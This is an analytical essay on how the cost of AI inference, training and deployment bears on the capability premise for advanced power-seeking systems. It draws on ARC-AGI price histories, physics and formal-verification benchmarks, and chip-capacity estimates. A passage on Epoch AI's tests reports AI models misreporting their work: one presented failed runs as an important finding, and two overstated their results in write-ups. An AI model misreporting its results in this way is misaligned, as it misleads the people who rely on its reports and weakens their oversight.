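Until better data exist, a fivefold fall per year is a reasonable central estimate for the inference cost of long agentic tasks. It is close to the SWE-bench estimate, Denain's FrontierMath example, the decline in open-weight prices and Epoch AI's rate for scores that are two years old. But only the SWE-bench estimate measures agents, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. A range of 1.5-fold to 13-fold reflects the uncertainty better than any single number. The costs of human checking and experiments need a separate, slower rate.

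## High scores at prohibitive cost and when they become affordable

AI developers sometimes reach a high score early by spending far more on each task than the answer is worth. In the best-documented case, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved most of a set of visual puzzles in December 2024 at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. People solved the same kind of puzzle for about $5. Such a result shows that a capability is possible, but it supports the financial clause only if the price later falls far enough. In this case it did, as another model scored slightly higher by the summer of 2026 for two cents per puzzle.

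### The o3 preview

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of ARC Prize's three tests. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

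At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing on 100 puzzles that it keeps private:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Current cost estimate per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

A sample is one independent attempt at the puzzle. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the higher score came from making more attempts rather than longer ones. According to ARC Prize, the higher setting used about 172 times as much computing. Across the 100 puzzles, it cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 for each extra solution.

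ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the model cost about 5 times as much as a person at the lower setting and 900 times as much at the higher one. Ord (2025) called the larger run "preposterous" and calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to solve puzzles that took his ten-year-old child about four minutes.

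The result was still a real advance. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to these scores. But part of the gain may have come from practice on this kind of puzzle, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

### One run, three prices

OpenAI never sold the preview, so its tokens had no list price. ARC Prize had to borrow a price from another model, and it changed its choice twice:

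| Assumed price per million tokens | When ARC Prize used it | Cost per puzzle at 75.7% | Cost per puzzle at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | December 2024 | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | March 2025 | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro) | December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 |

The number of tokens was the same throughout. ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run, so the $3,420 is calculated from the token count. The price of $60 per million tokens follows from a bill that the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. A lower-compute run on 400 public puzzles used 111 million tokens and cost $6,677.

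ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price because its first estimate for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. According to Dataconomy (2025), ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop thought o1-pro was a closer guide to the true cost, given how much computing o3 used. At that price, even the smaller run would have cost $20,100, about twice the $10,000 limit under which it had qualified for first place on the public leaderboard.

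Before the change, Ord thought that o3 broke the trend of OpenAI's o1 models on a chart of score against the logarithm of cost. The tenfold higher price moved o3 a full step to the right on that chart but left the o1 models in place. Ord then judged that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend" and that its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. The later cut to $80 moved o3 most of the way back, which undercuts his claim that o3 was barely above the trend but not his point about training.

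One row of ARC Prize's table seems not to reflect that price cut. It still lists the lower-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is the cost of 111 million tokens at $600 per million. At $80 per million, those tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The row below it, for the larger public run, does use the $80 price. As a result, the larger run appears to have cost only 11 times as much, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

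Cost estimates based on a headline ratio can be misleading. Willison multiplied the smaller run's cost of $6,677 by 172 and estimated that the larger public run cost about $1.15 million. ARC Prize later published a count of 9.5 billion tokens for the larger run, which puts its cost at $570,000 at the same price per token, or about 86 times that of the smaller run.

*OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, published by The Decoder, reports that the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 was smaller than the preview and had a different architecture. Its price therefore doesn't show what the preview cost. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. Buyers paying its list price could not get the preview's score of 87.5%.

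### The waiting time

If a capability is too expensive today, a simple formula estimates how long it will take to become affordable. Let C be today's cost, C* the affordable cost and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. Setting this equal to C* and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C/C*) / ln(r).

For o3's higher score, C is $4,560 and C* is the $5 a person would charge, so the cost has to fall 912-fold. At Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, this would take 2.7 years from December 2024, making the score affordable in August 2027. At a fivefold annual fall, it would take 4.2 years, until March 2029.

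Because the formula uses logarithms, even large errors in the starting cost change the wait fairly little. The o1-pro price made the run ten times as expensive as the first estimate, but a tenfold increase adds only 0.9 years if costs fall 13-fold a year, or 1.4 years if they fall fivefold. Errors in the affordable cost, C*, also have a limited effect. Paying $5 for a puzzle that takes four minutes is equivalent to $75 an hour. If people would do it for $15 an hour, C* falls to $1 and the wait grows by 0.6 years at the faster rate or one year at the slower rate.

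Errors in the rate of decline matter more. If costs fell 1.5-fold a year, the low end of the plausible range for long agentic tasks, the same fall would take almost 17 years.

A constant rate of decline is also a simplification. Suppose the decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, and then stays at 4.7-fold. The cost falls to $13 in two years and to $5 about seven months later. That takes 2.6 years in total, almost the same as with a constant 13-fold decline each year.

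The slowdown might also continue. To model this, let g = ln(r) be the yearly decline in logarithms, and suppose it shrinks exponentially from its starting value g₀ at a rate k. After t years the logarithm of the cost has fallen by

(g₀/k) × (1 − e^(−kt)).

This never exceeds g₀/k, so the total fall in cost has a limit. With Epoch AI's two rates, g₀ is 4.32 and k is 0.51, which limits the fall to about 4,500-fold. The o3 score would still become affordable after 3.2 years, but a capability that initially cost $34,200 per puzzle would level off at about $7.60 and never reach $5.

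| How the cost falls | Wait from $4,560 | Wait from $34,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold every year | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold every year | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5-fold every year | 17 years | 22 years |
| 75-fold at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years, then constant | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 75-fold at first, slowing without end | 3.2 years | Never |

The last row is the only one where the assumed token price determines whether the capability ever becomes affordable. Two rates are too few to show which kind of slowdown is right, and no benchmark has a long enough record to show this either.

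### What happened to the price

The cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 fell faster than all of these projections. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model dated 31 July 2026 had a verified score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle on the same kind of private set. The fastest projection in the table would have put the cost at about $26 by then, and a constant 13-fold decline would have put it at $73.

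The cost had fallen about 228,000-fold in 19 months, or roughly 2,000-fold a year, and was 250 times lower than the $5 a person charged. The score therefore became affordable by July 2026, and perhaps well before, since an earlier model may have reached it for under $5.

Lower token prices can explain only a small part of the saving, so most of it must have come from using far fewer tokens. Solving a puzzle for two cents with 57 million tokens would require a price of $0.00035 per million, far below what any provider charges.

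The starting price was also unusually high for the score. OpenAI was trying to get the best possible result, and ARC Prize later described the test as applying "near-max resources" to the benchmark. Much cheaper systems were already close. When ARC Prize published the o3 result, it noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on another private set. A forecast that starts from the cost of an all-out attempt will tend to overestimate how long the score will take to become affordable, because some of that cost disappears as soon as anyone looks for a cheaper method.

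Developers have also worked hard on this kind of puzzle. In late 2025 the company Poetiq combined GPT-5.2 with its own reasoning software and reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. One observer objected, according to The Decoder, that the approach is specific to ARC-AGI. If so, part of the fall in price reflects better methods for ARC puzzles rather than cheaper general reasoning, and a rate of 2,000-fold a year would be a poor guide to how quickly the cost of a research project or a hacking campaign will fall.

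Ord's critics had told him that o3's price would soon come down. On this benchmark they were right, although the estimate rose tenfold first.

### Later cases

The same pattern appeared on ARC-AGI-2 within a year. The released o3 scored 2.9% in April 2025, at $2.52 per puzzle. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best verified system scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, while a cheaper one scored 37.6% at $2.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 then scored 61.4% at $0.04. The price of scoring at least 54% had fallen 750-fold in under eight months, a drop that would have taken about 2.6 years at a rate of 13-fold a year.

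Competition entries went further by December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It used an open model and ran for twelve hours on four L4 chips, a modest Nvidia processor. At an assumed rent of $1 per chip-hour, the run would cost $48, less than the best system of 2025 cost to run on two puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the competition's private puzzles, where the previous year's winner had scored 24%.

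These running costs exclude considerable preparation. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters on such small hardware, Frieder removed parts of it, stored the rest at very low precision and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. One of the selected entries also used reinforcement learning. Like the extra training that companies give their smaller models, this work raises the cost of building a model to lower the cost of running it.

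The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still expensive in September 2026. The test replaces the grids with short games that have no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a 99.9% score on a run that cost $18,817. People received $115 for a 90-minute session attempting about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $17.80 per completed game.

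ARC Prize reports the total cost of the run but not the cost per game. If the run covered 50 games, the AI cost about $376 per game, or 21 times as much as a person. If it covered 100, the AI cost about 11 times as much. If costs fall between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, the formula gives a wait of roughly 11 to 23 months until the AI costs the same as a person, a forecast that can be checked by the summer of 2028.

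A somewhat lower score may already be cheap. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 after nine hours on one chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run cost $18, about as much as a person earned for completing one game. The games and the scaffolding differed from those in the GPT-6 Astra test, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on the scaffolding. With ARC Prize's standard scaffolding, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7% for $26,098. The 99.9% run cost 28% less and used scaffolding that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

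More reasoning even made the model cheaper to run. With the standard scaffolding, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off, and 62.7% for about half that amount at the maximum setting. An agent that thinks before it moves can finish a game in fewer moves, and each move it avoids saves the cost of rereading the record. A high bill on an agentic test may therefore reflect a poor set-up rather than the necessary cost of the capability.

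### Possible now, feasible later

An expensive success is strong evidence for the technical half of the capability premise, at least for the skill that the test measures. It also provides a starting value for C in the formula, which a failure at every budget does not. For example, o3 failed on about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 samples, and its results don't show what solving them would have cost.

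How far the same result supports the financial clause depends on the test of feasibility. The larger o3 run met the running-cost part of the affordability test, since OpenAI could clearly pay for it, but it failed the labour test by a factor of 900. The cost looked absurd mainly because the tasks were worth so little. An average Astra run in *AgentTime* cost about $18, so 1,024 attempts would cost about $18,400. Nobody would pay that to fix a small bug, but an intelligence agency might well pay it to break into a rival's network.

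For the labour and scale tests, an expensive success counts only to the extent that one expects its price to keep falling. Because Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, the rate of decline matters less than it would in a business forecast. Even if costs fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, they would fall more than 50-million-fold between 2026 and 2070. At that rate, a capability that first appeared at a million times the human price would become competitive after about 34 years. The main uncertainty is whether the decline could stop while some dangerous capability was still too expensive.

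### Signs of a lasting cost barrier

The clearest sign of a barrier would be a fixed-performance price that stopped falling while still above C*. A few flat months, like those in Zhu's price index in 2026, would be weak evidence, because large drops often come with a single release. But a price that normally fell fivefold a year should fall 25-fold in two years. If it fell less than twofold in that time on several benchmarks, while developers were still competing to lower it, a barrier would be the most likely explanation. A price already below human cost, such as DeepSeek's two cents per puzzle, would not need to fall further.

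Another sign of a barrier would be successive models levelling off at the same score however much was spent running them. ARC Prize notes that a model's score typically flattens as its thinking time increases. The o3 preview gained about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, going from 87.5% to 95% would have taken 26 times as many tokens, or about $120,000 per puzzle. But one model's curve is a poor guide to the next one's. DeepSeek's model passed o3's best score at a tiny fraction of the cost.

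New capabilities might also first appear at a higher cost each year, relative to what people charge. If this cost ratio rises by a factor of a every year, the waiting time grows by ln(a)/ln(r) years each year. Suppose capabilities that appear in 2026 cost the same as a person, and a and r are both 5. Capabilities that appear in 2027 would take one year to become affordable, those from 2028 would take two, and so on. A capability would have to appear by 2048 to be affordable by 2070. In this example, rising entry costs would halve the speed at which affordable AI improves but not stop it. The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data found no such rise in the cost ratio.

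A permanent barrier is easier to explain if part of the cost doesn't fall. If the token cost c in the earlier formula (c + v)/p falls, while the cost of checking v and the success rate p stay the same, a solved task becomes affordable when (c/r^t + v)/p = C*, which gives

t = ln(c / (pC* − v)) / ln(r).

The formula has no solution if v is at least pC*. Suppose a person does a task for $240, and an agent spends $400 on tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. If checking costs $60 per attempt and token costs fall fivefold each year, the agent becomes competitive in 1.2 years. If checking costs $120, the agent never becomes cheaper than the person, even with free tokens. Evaluators could detect this kind of barrier by reporting token costs separately from the costs of checking and experiments, because the total would level off while the token cost kept falling.

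Little in physics suggests that thinking must be expensive. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. A physical system can therefore solve such games with very little energy, although this doesn't prove that computer chips can come close.

Prices could fall on familiar tests while the underlying capability stays expensive, if cheap models do well only on those tests. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at the same setting, although ARC-AGI-2 was harder for people too. The best check is to compare cheap models with the expensive model that first reached the same score, using new tasks written after the cheap models were released. If the cheap models do much worse, the old capability still costs close to its original price.

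## From cheap test tasks to the systems the premise describes

Even if the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has really fallen, a low cost per solved task might be a poor guide to what an APS system would cost. Benchmark tasks may be easier than the work such a system would do, the price of running a model leaves out most of the cost of building it, and there may be too few chips to run many copies.

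### Physics calculations for under $3

Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, and theoretical physics now has good cost data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring areas considerably longer. One problem, about black holes, requires finding a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and writing a program to solve them. It took one of the *TheoPhysEval* authors about a day.

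The agents could search the web and run programs. The researchers set no limit on spending, but they stopped most tasks after eight hours. Each agent went through the problems once:

| Agent | Solved, out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |
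| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 |

These are list prices. For GLM, the researchers actually paid $180 for a subscription that also covered a second round without web access.

At $100 an hour, a day of an expert's time costs $800, so GPT-6 Astra's cost ratio is about 0.3%. Even if the expert needed only an hour, the ratio would be 2.4%.

A buyer without an answer key would also have to check the results, which could cost far more than the tokens. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. If the only reliable check were to redo the calculation, a solved problem would cost about $819, slightly more than hiring the expert to solve it. The saving depends on a cheaper check, such as a known special case that the answer must reproduce.

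The problems also cover only a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means applying known techniques to extend an existing result. Before that, a physicist has to construct a theory, choose a question and turn it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and when asked for new problems, they tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers couldn't quantify these impressions, but they note that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they have solved important open problems in mathematics.

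*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish, so its tasks are closer to whole projects. GPT-6 Astra's average cost at its maximum reasoning setting was $26.91 per attempt, about 12 times its average in *TheoPhysEval*. The median was $15.24, and one attempt in twenty cost more than about $91. At the low end, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 41 cents at a lower reasoning setting.

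Setting the cost per solved task, (c + v)/p, equal to H, the price a person would charge, gives the success rate at which the agent breaks even:

p* = (c + v)/H.

Suppose a project would take a physicist a week and cost $4,000. If checking is free, the agent breaks even at $26.91 per attempt by succeeding 0.7% of the time. If a physicist needs a day to check each attempt, the agent has to succeed 21% of the time. Doubling the token bill would raise that required success rate by less than one percentage point. For research of this kind, whether an agent passes the labour test will probably depend on its success rate and the cost of checking.

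### Proofs, proteins and software flaws

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing in a certain way. Until recently, people had to do most of the expensive work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project Anthropic carried out with its partner Theorem.

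The new proofs cover much less, so 123 times $4 million is not a valid estimate of the saving. One, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A fair cost ratio would compare the cost of tokens and staff time for each library with what experts would charge to prove the same narrow property. The project is still good evidence that a shortage of experts no longer limits such proofs to a few important programs.

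Anthropic used a team of agents to translate a larger proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents finished in just under two weeks and wrote about six billion tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $300,000. If output made up 40% of the bill, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in *TheoPhysEval*, the total would be about $750,000. At that cost, the agents would pass the labour test if the same job took people more than about four person-years.

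Proof checkers also cut the cost of human review. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked automatically. People have to trust only the roughly 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. At an assumed 50 lines an hour, reviewing those lines would take 520 hours and cost $52,000. Reading the whole proof at the same speed would take 65 person-years.

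Few other powerful tasks have such a checker, and even in hacking the cost of checking depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors often crash a program, so automatic tools can cheaply sort through thousands of suspected flaws. A logic bug, such as one that lets a customer see another's invoices, breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave and usually causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best. That suggests buyers don't need elaborate scaffolding, although a simple method can still use many tokens.

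The cost of finding a flaw also depends on whether one counts the whole search. Suppose a company pays for 500 runs at $20 each, and they produce 200 reports, of which 25 describe real flaws. The search costs $10,000, or $400 per flaw. If an engineer spends half an hour on each report at $100 an hour, the cost rises to $800 per flaw. The run that found the worst flaw cost only $20, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, and an attacker who needed that particular flaw might have had to pay for all 500.

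In biology, computing outside the language model can be the main expense. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the company let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on rented computing to design proteins that attach to a chosen molecule. Few protein designers could afford this. A later internal model rewrote the code of more than 30 biology models in under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. If the computing bill fell in proportion, the same design work would cost up to $2,500 per target. AI can therefore help bring down costs other than tokens quickly, but laboratory tests of the designs would still cost money.

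High prices matter least in fields where good answers are worth a lot. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, so they built their benchmark from fields where they expect leading models to have the most impact, including cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research. These fields overlap heavily with the skills on Carlsmith's list. A system that is too expensive for routine office work could still be worth its price on the tasks that matter most for the capability premise.

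### Work that models still fail

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

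Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that having AI check AI may not be a reliable way to save money.

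A model that never meets the standard has an infinite cost per solved task, but its drafts can still be useful. Suppose an employee would take 40 hours to write a report, at a cost of $4,000, and a model produces a draft for $30. If the employee can bring the draft up to standard in 15 hours, the report costs $1,530, or 38% as much. If finding and fixing the mistakes takes 45 hours, the report costs $4,530, more than it would have without the draft. A score of 65% doesn't show which case is more realistic, because models may be earning the easier points, as Hong and colleagues point out.

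Even when the draft saves money, the employee still does part of the work. Carlsmith's definition requires near-complete automation, so the 38% figure is evidence that AI assistance is cheap, but it doesn't establish what an APS system would cost.

Tasks can move quickly from assistance to automation. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

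Money did not make up for missing ability in another Epoch AI test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two models that had never seen the human method ran thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

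The o3 preview succeeded at a high price that could later fall. These failures give no price for success, so they are mainly evidence about the technical half of the capability premise.

Cheap results in physics and formal verification narrow the gap between test tasks and the work powerful systems would do when someone has already stated the problem precisely and the answer is easy to check. They do little to narrow it for choosing problems, designing experiments and judging results. Nobody yet knows what success at these tasks would cost, because models don't succeed reliably enough to measure it. But few of the failures look like cases in which a model could do the work, but at too high a cost.

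### What it costs to build a leading model

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Single training runs use much less computing than these totals might suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates have typically been too high and that better algorithms have contributed more than computing to recent growth in capabilities.

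Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $280 million on rented chips. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Anthropic's budget for protein design implies a rent of $4 per chip-hour. A company with its own chips would probably pay less.

| Operations in the final training run | Cost at $4 per chip-hour | For comparison |
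|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $280 million | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 |
| 10^28 | $28 billion | Less than Anthropic's current yearly spending on computing |
| 10^29 | $280 billion | Just under Cotra's ceiling for a $30 trillion economy |
| 10^31 | $28 trillion | The lowest of Cotra's middle estimates for transformative AI |

A single company could therefore carry out a final run 100 times as large as those used to train most of this year's Claude models, if it could get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. On the same assumptions, that fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours and 10^28 in under six months. The last row of the table shows how much the answer depends on what an APS system would need. Better algorithms would lower the cost in that row, but no one knows by how much.

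The final run is also only part of the building cost, B. Ten runs of $280 million each would come to $2.8 billion, or 7% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year at its current rate. The other 93% goes to serving customers, running experiments and training unreleased models, in unknown proportions. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that experiments take a substantial share. If a whole project costs five times its final run, as Cotra assumes, B would be $1.4 billion, but the true figure could be several times higher.

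### Why running costs reveal so little about building costs

A company can recover a large investment through a small charge on each of many tasks, so a low inference price doesn't show that a model was cheap to build. Spread over 10 billion tasks, a building cost of $1 billion adds only 10 cents to each, and one of $10 billion adds $1. An outsider who sees a price of $2.37 can't tell these cases apart without knowing the number of tasks, the real cost of running the model and the company's profit margin.

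Distillation separates the price of running a model even further from the cost of developing it. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a large model, then $20 million on training a small one to imitate it. The small model may be very cheap to run, but nobody could have made it this way without the large one. The price of a fixed level of performance can therefore fall year after year while each new leading model costs more to develop.

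The two costs do meet in reinforcement learning. Each attempt that a model makes at a training task is a piece of inference, so the building cost is

B = F + n(c + v),

where n is the number of attempts, c the real cost of each, v the cost of grading it and F everything else.

Suppose a developer makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, 6.4 million in total, and its real costs equal list prices. The attempts would cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's average cost in *TheoPhysEval* and $172 million at its average in *FrontierPhysics*. If the tasks were long projects that cost $1,000 per attempt, the total would be $6.4 billion. Spending another $1,000 on experiments to grade each attempt would double that.

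If building an APS system requires training it on projects that take people months, a high inference cost per attempt could make the system unaffordable to build as well as to use. Cheaper inference would lower both costs, although developers may spend the savings on longer tasks or more attempts.

Inference is also part of the cost of building a system when agents do some of the research. Claude's work on the biology models shows that agents can already make existing software more efficient. But Epoch AI's test of training methods gives less reason to expect that buying more agent time will soon produce the larger ideas that algorithmic progress depends on.

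Reports of cost per solved task measure running costs and give little evidence about building costs. Spending data give somewhat more. Companies already pay for models that can do some expert work, and Kaplan's figure suggests that the final training run could cost much more before it exceeded their budgets. How much an APS system would cost to build remains unknown.

### How many agents the chips could run

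Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run at once on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. The calculation has three steps:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make.
2. Convert the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300.
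3. Multiply by the number of agents that each chip can serve at once.

An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. With today's most capable models, the chips could run roughly 33 million to 167 million agents at once. Because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

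The third step depends on how a data centre divides its chips among users. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test of this that replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent active throughout. A chip that serves more agents responds to each more slowly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 served 57.5 agents in Nvidia's results, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. To run 33 million to 167 million of the most capable agents, each of those chips would have to serve only one to five.

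Several assumptions make the estimate generous. It counts chips from when they could be produced, but Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction and other constraints could delay their use. Electricity could be one such constraint, since Nvidia's results imply about 61,400 agents per megawatt, and 1.9 billion agents would therefore need around 31 gigawatts. The estimate also treats all the chips as available for agents, although companies will use many of them for training and other services. Finally, it counts hours without allowing for differences in the quality of the work, and millions of agents that fail Epoch AI's employee standard could not replace millions of researchers.

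Nobody controls all of these chips, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But OpenAI alone could run about 2.4 million agents if all its computing power came from chips that served 1.4 agents each, as the H200 did, and many more with newer chips. One company's share could therefore be enough to pass a scale test that requires 100,000 copies.

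Someone would also have to be able to pay for so many copies. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Combining the extremes of this range with those of the range for the number of agents gives a price of roughly $78,000 to $795,000 for an agent that runs all year. For a full-time employee's hours, the price is about $19,000 to $190,000, compared with $200,000 for a professional at $100 an hour. Running 100,000 agents continuously for a year would cost $8 billion to $80 billion.

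Current prices are unlikely to last, as one reader of the article, Duane McMullen, objected. Li and Bye themselves say that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents. A glut of chips would hurt the companies that bought them, but it would make running many copies cheaper for everyone else, including anyone who wanted to run an APS system.

The estimate is for today's models, and an APS system could need much more computing per copy. If it needed 1,000 times as much as today's most capable agents, the chips could run about 33,000 to 167,000 copies. But each copy would cost $78 million to $795 million a year at current prices, so a budget of $100 billion would pay for only about 130 to 1,300. Such a system would fall far short of the scale test at 100,000 copies, although a state could afford a small group of copies.

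Growth in capacity could make up for part of that. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also reflects memory and communication between chips, which matter more for inference than a count of operations suggests. If 4.6-fold annual growth continued, it would offset a 1,000-fold increase in computing per copy in about four and a half years, compared with just over seven years at 2.6-fold.

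Neither rate can continue indefinitely. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Later gains would have to come increasingly from more efficient chips and models. Even so, the evidence does more to narrow the gap between one affordable copy and many copies than to narrow either of the other two gaps. If a system had running costs like those of today's best agents, there would be enough chips to run very large numbers of copies. If it needed 1,000 times as much computing, passing the scale test would depend on several more years of growth and falling prices.

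## Turning the cost evidence into a probability

The capability premise requires two things, so its probability is a product:

P(premise) = P(possible) × P(feasible | possible).

P(possible) is the chance that someone will be able to build an APS system by the deadline, whatever it costs. P(feasible | possible) is the chance that such a system, if possible, will pass the chosen feasibility test. Cost evidence mainly changes P(feasible | possible). If P(possible) is 0.9, the premise's probability can't exceed 0.9 even if computing becomes free.

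This limits how far cost evidence can raise Carlsmith's 65%. If that figure combines an 80% chance that the AI is technically possible with an 81% chance that it is affordable, cost evidence can raise it to at most 80%. If it reflects only technical doubt, cost evidence can't raise it at all.

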